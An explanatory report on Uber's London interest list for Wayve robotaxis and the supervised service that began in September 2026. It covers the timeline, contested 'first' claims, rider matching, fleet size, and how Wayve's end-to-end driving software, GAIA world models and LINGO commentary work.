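# Uber's London robotaxi sign-ups and the Wayve service that followed

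## What Uber announced in June 2026 and what happened next

On 8 June 2026 the ride-hailing company Uber opened an "interest list" in its app for Londoners who wanted to ride in cars with self-driving software from the British company Wayve. Uber set no launch date, but Brussels Signal's *Uber opens sign-ups for London robotaxis ahead of launch ‘in months’* reported that the company indicated commercial operations could begin "in the coming months", subject to final clearance from regulators. Regulators gave that clearance in August, and paid rides began on 3 September in electric Ford Mustang Mach-Es with a licensed driver in the front seat.

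Uber has matched passengers with cars through its app since 2010. Two University of Cambridge students founded Wayve, which writes driving software, in 2017, according to Reeves (2026) in *Self-driving robotaxis to begin carrying passengers on UK roads*. Wayve has tested its cars in London since 2018, according to Movemnt. Its product, the Wayve AI Driver, turns data from a car's sensors into driving actions. In 2023, before the Uber service, Wayve began a year-long commercial trial of the software, delivering groceries for the supermarket chain Asda in Park Royal, west London. *Driverless cars in London* (Lewis, 2026) describes the trial, in which a Wayve supervisor and an Asda employee rode in each vehicle.

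Transport for London (TfL) runs much of the capital's transport and licenses its taxis and minicabs, which are legally distinct. Taxis are black cabs, which passengers can hail in the street. Their drivers have passed the Knowledge, a test that involves memorising more than 100 square miles of city streets, according to The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London’s narrow streets* (2026). A minicab, or private hire vehicle, may carry only passengers who have booked through a licensed operator. The operator, driver and vehicle must all be licensed by the same authority (TfL, 2025). Wayve's cars are private hire vehicles, so passengers cannot hail them in the street.

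### Robotaxis, supervised rides and Level 4

A robotaxi is a hired car driven by software, whether or not a human sits ready to take over. The London Assembly's *The rise of Robotaxis in London* (2026) uses "driverless taxis" as another name for robotaxis, and much of the press also treats the terms as interchangeable. They need to be kept separate for the London service because Uber and Wayve launched it with supervised rides, in which the software drives while a licensed private hire driver, the supervising driver, watches from the front seat and can take control. In a driverless ride, nobody would be in that seat. The Irish Times reported that on a demonstration trip two days before the launch, the driver's hands stayed on his lap while the steering wheel moved by itself.

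Level 4 is an engineering term from the Society of Automotive Engineers, an American standards body that grades automation from zero to five. At Levels 1 and 2, the driver remains in charge and the car helps with features such as adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the traffic ahead. At Level 4, the car needs no human fallback within stated conditions, such as a defined area. At Level 5, it needs no human fallback in any conditions. Lewis adds that the Department for Transport no longer uses the levels in its own work.

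The Level 4 grade describes what a system can do, or what its makers intend it to do. It doesn't specify whether anyone is at the wheel or who is responsible for the driving, and a company can test Level 4 technology with a human in every car. Radio X's *Uber robotaxis set for London debut after getting minicab licences* (2026) explains that a private hire licence requires a qualified driver to be present and that the driver remains responsible for the car. A press release can therefore correctly describe a Mustang as Level 4 even though its licence requires a driver at the wheel.

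### The timeline

- 10 June 2025: The Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, brought pilots of self-driving taxi- and bus-like services forward by a year, to spring 2026, in the UK government's *Driving innovation* (2025). On the same day Wayve and Uber announced that they would develop and launch Level 4 trials on London's public roads.
- 25 February 2026: Wayve (2026) announced new funding and forecast commercial robotaxi trials before the end of the year.
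- Around the start of June 2026: The government opened applications for its pilot scheme, the one under which a service may run without a driver. Reeves, writing on 8 June, dated this to the previous week.
- 8 June 2026: Uber opened the interest list. The companies made the announcement at London Tech Week, according to City AM's *Uber and Wayve open waitlist for London robotaxis*.
- 5 August 2026: News came that TfL had approved a supervised service with up to 15 vehicles, on trial for a year. The figures are those of Caroline Russell, who chairs the London Assembly's Transport Committee, in the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026).
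- 3 September 2026: Paid supervised rides began. By then more than 140,000 Londoners had signed up, Uber (2026) reported.

### The forecasts against the outcome

The June 2025 plan was more ambitious than the service that followed. Wayve and Uber described "fully autonomous vehicles", and Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, spoke of launching "a driverless ride-hailing service with Uber, starting in London". They gave no date but promised a timeline for the trials in the following months. The spring 2026 date in circulation came from the government, which also promised that firms could run small services without a safety driver for the first time.

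Journalists combined the two announcements differently. The BBC, in a passage that Human Progress quotes, reported that Uber would trial cars "with no human safety driver at the wheel" in London the next spring. AFP's *Uber to launch self-driving taxis in London* (2025) correctly reported that Uber's pilot would start with a human in the driver's seat and become driverless later. As late as January 2026, Lewis, a researcher at the London Assembly, still expected the first London trials that didn't need a safety driver to begin that spring, if the government and TfL confirmed it. Lewis warned that it was not clear whether customers would be able to ride in the trial cars.

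No driverless service began in spring 2026, the government's target, though operators could apply to the scheme from about the end of the season. Ministers had said that such cars "could be available" to book, so on a generous reading they kept their promise. When the supervised rides began in September, TfL told AFP that no operator had yet started the approval process for fully autonomous vehicles, and that its own guidance would appear "shortly" (AFP report in Naharnet, *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*). Reuters's *Uber and AI-firm Wayve launch London's first robotaxis* (Sandle, 2026) lists delays at TfL among the remaining barriers. According to the BBC, the government had first aimed for 2026, then moved the date to the second half of 2027, and then created the faster route for small pilots. It still plans to bring the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, Britain's law on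 self-driving vehicles, fully into force in the second half of 2027.

The forecasts made in June 2026 were more modest and more accurate. Kaity Fischer, who leads Wayve's robotaxi business, told the Press Association that the company looked forward to launching "in the next couple of months". *Uber and Wayve set to launch first UK robotaxis in summer*, a news report that survives under the University of Georgia's name, put the start "as early as this summer". In it, Fischer explained that Wayve was waiting for the last few approvals. The rides began on 3 September, 87 days after the interest list opened. That fits "in the coming months" but is nearly four weeks later than "a couple of months". It was still summer if the season ends at the autumn equinox, but meteorological summer had ended three days earlier.

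The companies had also said in June that a human would sit behind the wheel at first, that fares would equal those of ordinary Uber rides and that the fleet would be small. All of this was true on 3 September. The service area and authorised fleet were smaller than some company statements had suggested. Kendall had looked forward in June to pickups and drop-offs "from our King's Cross HQ to Heathrow", but at launch the cars could go anywhere in London except the airports, according to Wayve (2026). Wendy Lee, head of product at Uber, told AFP that the number of vehicles would be "in the order of dozens to start", when the companies had authorisation for 15.

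The accurate forecasts deserve little credit, because by June 2026 Wayve had been testing in London for eight years, the cars were already on the streets, and the companies were waiting for approvals to run a service with a driver in it. Russell commented in August that the approval was "not entirely unexpected". Driverless rides were harder to forecast, and in September neither Uber nor Wayve could give AFP a new start date for them. Their rival Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, told AFP it intended to carry passengers in London with nobody at the wheel by the end of the year, if the government approved. The Irish Times cited analysts who thought wider deployment might not come until 2027 or even 2028. Uber's page for passengers, *London, your autonomous ride is arriving*, describes a service with a trained private hire driver on board, under the government's code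 of practice for trials.

### In what sense the service was first

Nearly every report of the launch used the word "first", but for claims of very different scope. Axios' *Robotaxis arrive in London* (2026) claimed only that this was the first public robotaxi service in London. That claim is well supported, since none of the earlier London trials Lewis describes was a hire service open to the public. In 2018 the minicab firm Addison Lee and the software company Oxbotica set out to map Canary Wharf, aiming for self-driving services by 2021, but missed the target. Oxbotica demonstrated cars around the Olympic Park in Stratford in 2019. ServCity, a research programme whose partners included Nissan, tested on public roads between 2020 and 2023, and the Asda vans carried shopping.

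The June report that predicted a summer launch also predicted that London would have Europe's first commercial robotaxi service. By September the press was placing Zagreb first, though Reuters and AFP made slightly different claims. Sandle, for Reuters, called London the second European city after Zagreb where Uber offers robotaxis, while AFP called it the second city in Europe to have autonomous taxis from any company. The Croatian company Verne runs the Zagreb service with technology from the Chinese firm Pony.ai. Like the London service, it keeps a supervisor on board, so a stricter definition of "robotaxi" that excluded supervised services would not make London first.

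In its 3 September release, Wayve called the launch the UK's first autonomous ride-hailing service and "the first time autonomous trips are available in the United Kingdom". Uber used almost the same sentence but added "to the public". The ride-hailing claim is sound on the available record. On the day the interest list opened, the London Assembly noted that no company had yet rolled out autonomous passenger vehicles commercially in the UK. The claim about trips is wrong, even with Uber's addition, because an autonomous bus in Scotland had already carried members of the public.

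The bus was the AB1, which came out of a project named CAVForth. It crossed the Forth Road Bridge between Fife and the west of Edinburgh from May 2023 until 14 February 2025, and Stagecoach's *Ferrytoll to Edinburgh Park with AB1* calls it the UK's first registered autonomous bus service. Five full-size single-deckers ran on Stagecoach's public timetable over a 14-mile route, with room for an estimated 10,000 passengers a week, according to the BBC's *'World first' driverless bus service to be dropped*. *Automated Bus Service*, which reports a survey of people who had travelled on the AB1, describes the buses as operating at Level 4. TfL, which later licensed Wayve's cars, cited the service in its policy paper on automated vehicles as the world's first with full-sized self-driving buses (TfL, 2025). The operators withdrew it because too few people used it.

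If supervised driving counts as autonomous, Scotland's CAVForth buses came more than three years before Wayve's cars. The buses needed two members of staff on board even when the software was driving, but Wayve's cars also carry a supervising driver. If having a human at the wheel disqualifies the buses, it also disqualifies Wayve's Mustang, and the UK has yet to see its first autonomous trip of this sort. CAVForth may not have been the earliest case either. Arup, the engineering consultancy, mentions a 16-seat automated bus with a safety driver that began a passenger trial in Oxfordshire in January 2023.

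A narrower defence is that "trips" meant only journeys in a car that a passenger orders to a destination of their choice. No bus provides these, but this reading makes the claim about trips the same as the claim about ride-hailing. Fischer was more exact in June, when she told Reuters that this would be the first time the general public could "hail an autonomous vehicle" in the UK.

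## How riders sign up and are matched with a car

Passengers cannot order a Wayve car, so Fischer's word "hail" slightly overstates their control. According to STV News' *Uber launches first self-driving taxis in London*, customers book a standard Uber ride and may then be offered a Wayve car, which they can accept or reject. Riders can join the interest list to improve their chances of an offer, but they cannot guarantee one.

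### The setting in the app

To join the list, a rider with the latest version of the app opens Account, then Settings, scrolls down to Ride Preferences and selects "Autonomous vehicles". Before the launch, the button at the bottom of that screen read "Join interest list". Uber now calls the same setting an "AV preference", which the rider switches on. Riders pay nothing to sign up.

Before the launch, Uber told riders that members would receive updates, might get access to trips before the general public, and would have a better chance of a match once the service was running. Members seem to have had little early access. Wayve and Uber mentioned no members-only period when they announced the launch, and they opened the service immediately to anyone in London who requested an eligible type of ride. Riders can therefore get a Wayve car without ever having used the setting, and even those who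 joined on the first day may never get one.

Uber has not described a queue in which people who sign up first get rides first, although much of the press called the list a waitlist, including Curry (2026) in *Uber’s London Robotaxi Waitlist Signals a Bigger Autonomous Ride-Hailing Push*, and Uber's own page once used "waiting list". In its passenger guide, Uber promises people who opt in a higher chance of a match but doesn't say how much higher. Since more than 140,000 people have the same preference set, it can give them an advantage over riders who have not opted in, but not over one another.

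### From the request to the drop-off

Uber may match riders with a Wayve car when they request an UberX (standard), Uber Comfort (roomier) or Uber Electric. It never does so for other types of ride, such as UberXL (for larger groups) or UberX Share (for strangers travelling together), or for requests from teenagers' accounts.

Eastern Eye's *Uber's robotaxis cost the same as a normal ride* explains that Uber offers a Wayve car only after the rider has booked, and only if one is available nearby. The rider can confirm, and Uber then dispatches the car, or tap "Find another ride" to travel in an ordinary Uber. Riders have this choice each time they are offered a Wayve car, so opting in doesn't commit them to riding in one.

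When the car arrives, the rider checks the number plate and model against the app and unlocks the doors with the phone. A screen inside shows the rider's name. The rider can start the trip from this screen, which works in 64 languages and displays the car's planned path, according to Wayve. Up to four passengers can ride, in any seat but the driver's. The private hire licence requires a supervising driver, who will help passengers who need it. Uber asks passengers to keep conversation to a minimum because the driver is monitoring the car. To change the destination or stop early, riders can contact customer support through the app or the screen. A folding wheelchair fits in the boot, but a passenger who needs a wheelchair-accessible vehicle has to book Uber's separate Access service.

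The app shows the fare in advance, at the ordinary rate for the type of ride the passenger requested. After the ride, the app prompts the passenger for a rating but, unusually for Uber, not for a tip.

The cars are available seven days a week across all of London except the airports. This is a wider area than Uber had promised before the launch, when its page offered destinations "across select boroughs". Uber offers a Wayve car only to riders who are near one, and the wide area spreads the few cars thinly. Greater London covers roughly 1,570 square kilometres, so 15 cars spread evenly would each cover more than 100 square kilometres.

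### What the sign-up counts measure

More than 100,000 Londoners had joined the list by early August 2026, when TfL licensed the cars, according to AutoTechInsight's *Wayve and Uber advance autonomous ride services in London*. Burnett (2026), in *Tech firm Wayve has got the first licence from TfL*, attributed the same figure to the companies on 11 August. By the launch, the count had passed 140,000. Sign-ups averaged roughly 1,700 a day over the first eight weeks and 1,400 a day over the next four, though these rates are imprecise because both totals are round minimums. Interest evidently continued after the publicity of the first few days.

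The 140,000 people who signed up are equivalent to about one in 65 of London's more than nine million residents. Their sign-ups are good evidence of curiosity, since each person went through several menus in the app to find the setting. Because joining is free and carries no commitment, the total provides little evidence of willingness to pay. Even a completed trip wouldn't show whether the passenger would have paid more for a Wayve ride or wanted a discount, because it costs the same as an ordinary one.

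The sign-ups also don't measure willingness to ride with nobody at the wheel. Some people may have joined because the companies had promised a human at the wheel at first, while others may have hoped for a car without one, and the total includes both groups. Pollsters can at least ask people directly.

Some reports overstated what the interest list shows. Eastern Eye wrote that more than 100,000 London customers "surveyed" through Uber's app said they would choose a self-driving taxi if one were available. The figure matches the August count for the interest list, and Uber was probably describing the same people. If so, "would choose" goes too far, because they only asked for a better chance of an offer they could still refuse. The list also doesn't record people who would say no, as a survey would. Better measures would be the share of riders who accept a Wayve car when the app offers one,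 and the share who accept again after a first trip.

### How many cars there are

TfL's limit is 15 vehicles, but at the launch the companies mentioned only "a small number of vehicles". Sandle reported that fewer than 20 would be available, and The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service* gave both that figure and the limit of 15. CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* said that Uber had rolled out 15 cars that week. A week after the launch, Kersley (2026) put the number at 12 in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, an investigation for the local news outlet The Londoner.

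These figures are compatible if TfL allows 15 cars and Uber had put 12 into service. Both numbers fit "fewer than 20". The reports of 15 cars on the road may simply repeat the limit, or Kersley's count may be slightly low. The safest estimate for September is 12 to 15 cars, and Kersley's count appears to be the latest published. Sarfraz Maredia, Uber's head of autonomous mobility, said at the launch that the company planned to expand the fleet. Uber would need further permission from TfL to go beyond 15 cars.

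Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, welcomed the launch in the university's *WMG Professor welcomes Wayve-Uber announcement on autonomous rides* (2026) and argued that operators should introduce such systems gradually. But with so few cars, any one rider is unlikely to be matched with one. Kersley reports that Uber's app has 45,000 other licensed drivers in London, or 3,000 for each of the 15 Wayve cars.

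If Uber assigned each request at random among its 45,000 drivers and Wayve's cars, someone who took two Ubers a week for a year would have about a 3 per cent chance of being offered a Wayve car at least once. The true chance is probably higher, because many of the drivers work part-time or are off the road at any given time, while Wayve's cars can run for longer if supervising drivers take shifts. Opting in should raise the chance further, but Uber has not published the size of the effect.

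### How long the list would take to clear

The casual demand shown by the sign-ups far exceeds what the fleet can supply. If all 15 cars work every day and each makes 12 trips a day, a figure chosen for illustration, the fleet provides 180 trips a day. If every trip carries one person from the list and nobody rides twice, giving all 140,000 people one ride would take about 778 days, or more than two years. TfL's approval lasts for one year, in which the cars would make 65,700 trips, enough for fewer than half of the people on the list.

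| Cars | Trips per car per day | Trips per day | Days to give 140,000 people one ride each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | 180 | 778 |
| 12 | 12 | 144 | 973 |
| 15 | 20 | 300 | 467 |
| 32 | 12 | 384 | 365 |

Clearing the list within a year would take 32 cars at the assumed rate, more than double the 15 TfL has approved. Those 15 cars would each have to complete almost 26 trips a day, or one every 56 minutes around the clock.

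Some of the assumptions overstate the wait. Friends who had both joined the list could share a car, and if every trip carried two members, the total would fall to 389 days. Other assumptions understate it, because riders who never joined the list will take some of the trips, some people will ride more than once, and cars will spend days in the workshop. The estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, but most people on the list are unlikely to get a ride during the year unless the fleet grows or many of them turn down the offer.

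### What journalists reported from the cars

Uber expects the novelty to wear off quickly for those who get a ride. Annie Duvnjak, who works on its autonomous vehicle operations, said in June that passengers begin by watching the steering wheel, and then the ride "becomes magically boring" and they go back to their email, City AM reported. Journalists mostly wrote about a single trip, and they were still watching the wheel during it.

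The earlier accounts come from demonstrations that Wayve put on for the press, and the company had every reason to show its cars at their best. In February 2026 a Wayve Mustang took the Associated Press around a three-mile loop of north London, and Fortune (2026) carried the agency's report. The car steered itself without problems and held a steady 19 miles per hour, just under the limit, on a clear, straight road. The only rough moment came when a traffic light changed as the car approached, and it braked firmly enough to jolt the passengers forward. Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi reveals the future* describes a longer demonstration, of nearly an hour, in which the supervising driver never touched the steering wheel or pedals.

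Eastern Eye retold an account of the first ride by a British journalist in the new service. After a 30-second briefing from the supervising driver, the car drove through central London, past traffic lights and roadworks. At a mini roundabout, a cyclist paused and waved it forward, and it went. Then, as the car pulled away on a narrow side road, the rear doors of a parked van appeared to swing open. The car braked sharply, an alarm sounded inside and the supervising driver took control for a few seconds.

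Wayve later said that the driver had chosen to step in and that it was confident the software would have coped. No passenger could check that claim, because once a human takes over, nobody sees what the software would have done next. The car had already braked by itself, which supports Wayve's claim. Eastern Eye's account does not make clear why the alarm sounded. The alarm would weaken Wayve's explanation if it was a call for the driver to take over, but not if it was only a warning that the car was braking hard.

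Reporters also described the supervising drivers' hands differently. The Irish Times described a driver who kept his hands on his lap, even through construction zones, during the demonstration on 1 September. The same day, an Associated Press photographer pictured a driver with his hands ready to intervene, in a photo that ran with the agency's *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). Olivia Solon, who rode on a wet morning for Bloomberg, also described hands hovering over the steering wheel, according to The Next Web. The drivers may have had different habits, or the same driver may have moved his hands closer when the road looked difficult.

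In an article published in The Irish Times, black-cab driver Phil Farrelly said he had turned into a traffic jam near Tower Bridge about two weeks before the launch. He said two autonomous vehicles had met face to face on a one-lane road, and neither could get out until the humans on board took over. Farrelly competes with robotaxis, and the article doesn't identify the company that ran the cars. Waymo and the Chinese technology company Baidu were also testing in London at the time, so the vehicles may not have been Wayve's. But the problem he described is common on London's narrow streets, where drivers often have to work out who will reverse.

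## How Wayve's software drives the car

Suppose a Wayve Mustang is doing 20 miles per hour along a two-way London street when a bus turns in at the far end. Parked cars leave a channel 4 metres wide. The bus takes up about 2.5 metres and the Mustang about 1.9, so they cannot pass each other. There is a gap between two parked cars 20 metres ahead on the left. Many London drivers would pull into the gap, wait for the bus and drive on. This manoeuvre is hard for software because the right move depends on what the bus driver does.

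### From the sensors to the brakes

The Mustang detects the bus with cameras and radar. When TfL licensed the cars, Uber and Wayve described them as having "surround cameras and radar", according to CleanTechnica's *Wayve & Uber Can Now Deploy Robotaxis in London* (2026). That description doesn't include lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance by timing reflected pulses of light. Cameras record colour and fine detail, which the software needs for traffic lights and brake lights. Radar measures distance and speed directly and works in fog.

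Dickmann (2025), an independent engineer, rode in one of Wayve's development Mustangs near Stuttgart and described it in *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg*. It had cameras covering every direction, a radar at the front and no lidar, with a rack of Nvidia processors under the boot floor. The London cars may differ, because Wayve varies the equipment. In *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall told Sequoia Capital, an American investment firm, that the car they had just ridden in used only cameras, while some of Wayve's other cars had radar and lidar. The number of cameras on the London cars is uncertain. Kendall mentioned a dozen for a typical self-driving car, and Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* gives seven or eight.

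A computer in the car feeds the sensor data into a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. According to Ingenia, the network receives tens of millions of numbers as input ten times a second. At 20 miles per hour, the car travels about 90 centimetres between calculations.

The network also needs the car's speed and the passenger's destination. Wayve has publicly explained this step most clearly for LINGO-2, a model it used to drive a car through central London in 2024, but the network in the hired cars may work differently. According to IoT World Today's *Language Model Enhances Road Navigation, Provides Commentary*, one part of LINGO-2 converts the camera images into tokens, which are compact numerical codes. A second part combines the tokens with the car's speed and route to predict a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the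 next few seconds.

In the bus example, a good trajectory would curve left and stop in the gap. A controller, which is a separate and much simpler program, would turn the trajectory into steering, acceleration and braking. Stopping from 20 miles per hour within 20 metres takes steady braking of about 2 metres per second squared, which passengers would find gentle. The network can produce about 45 new trajectories in the four and a half seconds or so that the stop takes, so the car can change course if the bus driver stops to let it through.

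### One network or several modules

In Auto Express, Wayve's president, Erez Dagan, contrasted this design with systems that first build a full description of the surroundings and then add a separate layer to make decisions. Engineers call the older design modular. It usually has three main stages before the controller:

- Perception turns the sensor data into a list of objects. One entry might be a bus, 2.5 metres wide, 60 metres away and approaching at 5 metres per second.
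- Prediction estimates what each object will do. It might give a 90 per cent chance that the bus keeps coming and a 10 per cent chance that it stops.
- Planning compares possible responses, such as stopping in the lane, pulling into the gap or reversing. It scores each one for safety, legality and delay, and picks the best.

If a modular car ended up nose to nose with the bus, engineers could look up what each stage had produced. They might find that the perception stage had measured the bus's width incorrectly, that the prediction stage had forecast that the bus would wait, or that the planning stage had not evaluated the gap. They could then fix that stage and run the test again. But each stage passes on only the kinds of information its designers included. If the bus driver flashes the headlights to invite the car through and the list of objects has no entry for flashing headlights, the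 planner never receives the signal.

A single network can use the headlight flash without a hand-written rule if its training data includes enough drivers responding to such flashes. But if the car stops in the wrong place, engineers have no intermediate list to check. They have to experiment, for example by replaying the scene with a wider gap or without the headlights, to find out what changes the car's path.

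Wayve's system has some internal structure. Shirouzu, in *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans*, reports that it produces a "safety map" of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths. Engineers might be able to inspect the map, though Shirouzu doesn't explain whether it can override the path the network selects.

Dickmann saw a Wayve car handle a situation similar to the bus example. In an old-town street, parked vehicles had narrowed a sharp left turn to barely more than one lane, and a delivery van was coming the other way. The car slowed early, kept to the right and completed the turn without clipping the kerb or making the van brake hard. This was one success on a ride that Wayve arranged, but Dickmann has worked on automated driving for two decades and was sceptical before the ride.

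The stand-off near Tower Bridge that Farrelly described to The Irish Times may point to a harder problem, whichever company's cars were involved. When human drivers meet like this, one usually goes first because one is more patient or more assertive than the other. Two cars running the same software may both wait or both advance, and recordings of human drivers contain no examples of how to resolve that.

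### Learning from human drivers

End-to-end learning starts with imitation. At each recorded moment there is an observation o, which is what the sensors captured, and an action a, which is what the human driver did. The network is a function π_θ that turns an observation into an action, and θ stands for all its adjustable numbers, or parameters. Over N recorded moments, training searches for the θ that minimises the average gap between the two actions:

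(1/N) × Σ ℓ(π_θ(oᵢ), aᵢ)

Here ℓ measures the size of the gap. If the driver turned the wheel 4 degrees and the network's output was 3, the gap is 1 degree, and training adjusts θ slightly to shrink it. Wayve repeats this across millions of hours of data, according to *Self-driving taxis hit London* (Chan, 2026). Ingenia reports that much of the data comes from Wayve's own drivers and some from delivery vans run by Asda, Ocado and DPD.

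The formula can produce a bad path in the bus example. Suppose half the drivers in the data pulled into the gap and half stayed in the lane and stopped. If ℓ is the squared distance between the network's path and the driver's, the network can minimise its average error by stopping halfway into the gap, with the back of the car still blocking the bus. Developers can avoid this by training a network to propose several paths and give a probability for each.

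Another weakness appears only when the network drives the car. Every observation in its training comes from a position that a human driver had reached, but on the road the network's own actions determine what the cameras record next. At 20 miles per hour, a heading error of one degree moves the car 31 centimetres sideways in two seconds. In a 4-metre channel, that could put it closer to the parked cars than human drivers normally go. The network has few examples to copy from that position, so its next error is likely to be larger.

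Errors can multiply quickly if the car doesn't recover from them. Let ε be the chance of an error at each decision in a familiar situation, and T the number of decisions. If the car recovers at once from every error, the expected number of bad decisions is εT. In the worst case, one error leaves the car in unfamiliar situations for the rest of the trip, and every later decision is bad too. The expected total can then reach εT(T + 1)/2, which grows with the square of the trip's length. At ten decisions a second and an error rate of one in 10,000, a one-minute trip has 600 decisions, of which an expected 0.06 are bad with immediate recovery and 18 in the worst case.

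If the car can always get back on course within two seconds, or 20 decisions, the worst case falls from 18 bad decisions to 1.2. Human drivers supply the missing examples of recovery when they take over and show the network how to return from a position it should never have reached. Wayve used these corrections from the start. Ingenia describes an early demonstration in which a car learned to drive in a day from camera footage and occasional corrections. With less than 40 hours of driving data from around Cambridge, the system could soon go round the block and respond to traffic lights.

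Corrections cover only the mistakes that happen while a driver is there to catch them. With reinforcement learning, the software can also discover recoveries that nobody demonstrated. The software tries different actions and receives a numerical reward for good results, such as progress without a collision. It has to make mistakes to learn this way, so developers prefer to train it in simulation. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that in 2018 Wayve used reinforcement learning to train a driving system inside a simulator that was itself a neural network with only 100,000 parameters.

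Recent evidence from another company supports the method. In *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), researchers trained an end-to-end driving network further with reinforcement learning in a simulated world, then tested it on 1,000 scenes. It drove more safely and broke fewer rules than a leading end-to-end system, at a competitive speed. But the researchers built the training and test scenes with the same kind of simulator, so the network may have adapted partly to its quirks.

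Wayve also chooses which data to train on. Kendall described software that groups similar recordings, picks out unusual ones and finds situations where the system drives badly, so that training can concentrate on them. More recordings of empty motorways would do little to help the system handle an encounter with a bus.

### The GAIA world models

Wayve creates much of its simulated driving with GAIA, a series of world models. A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will develop, including how it will respond to the car's actions. GAIA generates video of streets that may never have existed, as a car's cameras would have recorded them.

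The latest version, GAIA-3, dates from December 2025. It has 15 billion parameters, twice as many as GAIA-2, and Wayve trained it on ten times more data, according to *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025). It is mainly for testing, and lets engineers generate dangerous variations on a scene, reproduce a test for a vehicle with differently placed cameras, or change the visual conditions. For example, they could take a recording in which the bus driver waited and generate a version in which the bus kept coming, then repeat it at dusk.

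Wayve reported that early studies of GAIA-3 found simulated tests "closely" mirrored real-world driving, and that the share of synthetic tests that had to be rejected fell fivefold. The first result matters more for safety, but James gives no figure for it. A useful figure would show how often software versions that fail in simulation also fail on the road, and how often versions that pass in simulation fail on the road. The fall in rejections suggests that more of the generated tests are usable, which saves engineers' time but does not show that the car drives better.

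Wayve and the University of Warwick are working on DriveSafeSim, a government-funded project to establish whether world models can support safety evaluation. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, concludes that no existing benchmark gives policymakers an adequate basis for judging a world model in safety-critical use.

Wayve's paper *GAIA-2* (Russell, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a more technical description of the model. A program called a tokenizer compresses the video from each camera around the car into numerical form. The model starts with the compressed recent video, fills the future frames with random noise, and gradually turns the noise into a plausible continuation. The researchers trained it with flow matching, a technique that teaches a network which way to push noisy data to make it realistic. Information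 about each camera's position and lens helps keep the views consistent, so that a bus leaving one camera's picture enters the next one correctly. Users can generate a scene from scratch, continue a real recording or replace part of one.

Wayve's 2023 model, GAIA-1, predicted the tokens of a video one after another, as a language model predicts words, according to *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026). It took video, text and driving actions as input. The model had 9 billion parameters and was trained on about 4,700 hours of British driving (Wayve, 2023).

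*GAIA-1* (2023) reported that its model reproduced the way a car pitches and rolls over speed bumps, and that other road users in the generated videos reacted to the car. It also reported that the model could generate driving beyond the edge of the road, which was absent from the training data. This is useful because a driving system's errors can compound and put the car in positions that human drivers avoid. The paper supports these claims with example videos, which show that the model can produce realistic reactions but not how often it produces unrealistic ones.

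Realistic video does not necessarily lead to better driving. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, lists this as a key open question for driving. Kendall credits world models with some of the cars' most human behaviour, such as edging forward at a blind turn until the cameras have a clear view. Autocar's reporter watched a Wayve car do this in north London, where a parked black cab blocked the view. But human drivers do this too, so the network could have learned it by imitation alone. To separate the explanations, Wayve would have to compare networks trained with and without a world model on the same driving data.

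### LINGO and the problem of explanation

LINGO is Wayve's attempt to build a driving network that can explain its driving. LINGO-2 predicts a trajectory and generates a written commentary on its driving. On its London drive, it followed a route, changed lanes, slowed for traffic and stopped at red lights. In *Driving with Language*, its announcement in Automotive World, Wayve calls LINGO-2 the first model combining vision, language and action to be tested on public roads.

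The earlier LINGO-1, from September 2023, could comment on driving but did not control the car. Wayve trained it on recordings of expert drivers describing what they were doing as they drove, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Wayve unveils AI model Lingo-1 open-loop driving commentator*. LINGO-2 improved on this by using the same model to produce both the commentary and the car's path.

Even so, LINGO-2's commentary may not give the real cause of the car's action. The model might output "pulling in to let the bus pass" when the brake lights of a car in front had changed the path. An engineer could check by editing the bus out of the video. If the commentary changed but the path stayed the same, the explanation was wrong. Without such tests, fluent commentary could lead passengers and regulators to trust it more than they should.

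### The case for Waymo's maps and lidar

Waymo's cars carry lidar as well as cameras and radar, and Waymo gives their range as up to 300 metres. They also use high-definition maps of the road layout and operate only in areas Waymo has mapped. In the bus example, the map would supply the width between the kerbs before the car arrived, and lidar would measure the bus and the parked cars. The planner could then work out early that the 2.5 plus 1.9 metres needed is more than the 4 metres available. Wayve's car has to judge the same space from images and radar, which is harder to do precisely.

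Maps help less when the street has changed. Fischer told City AM that London has 20 times as much construction as San Francisco, though this is a company's comparison. Waymo's sensors can also detect new roadworks, so an outdated map need not cause an accident, but keeping the maps current is a continuing expense that Wayve avoids.

Lidar is expensive as well. Autocar cites estimates starting at around $30,000 for converting one of Waymo's Jaguars, while Wayve claims to have cut its sensor costs to between $1,000 and $2,000. The real gap in sensor costs may be smaller, since the Waymo figure is an outside estimate for a whole conversion and the Wayve figure is the company's claim about sensors alone.

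Wayve's design is also quicker to move to new places. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that Wayve gave journalists rides in a Nissan in Tokyo four months after it first drove there. Siddartha Khastgir, the Warwick professor who welcomed the London launch, agreed in an interview with Shirouzu that end-to-end systems should be faster to develop and deploy, but he would not call either technology safer.

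The main argument against Wayve's approach is that outsiders cannot easily check it. Christian Senger, who runs Volkswagen's competing self-driving business, told Autocar that European regulators "will not accept end-to-end AI" because companies can't prove how it works. TfL has since licensed Wayve's cars, but with a human driver who is responsible for the driving, so Senger's prediction remains untested for services without one. Eiichi Akashi, technology chief at Nissan, a Wayve customer, called the system the "most advanced" but told Shirouzu that it was difficult to see how it makes decisions.

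Kendall replies that engineers now have good tools for studying neural networks, and that it is naive to expect any complex intelligent machine to trace each action to a single line of code. He is partly right, since large modular systems are also hard to understand as a whole, and a readable rule can still be a bad one. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, argues that programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers did not foresee. However, a regulator needs evidence that dangerous failures are rare, rather than a full explanation of every action. If it cannot inspect the software's reasoning, it has to rely more heavily on tests and miles driven.

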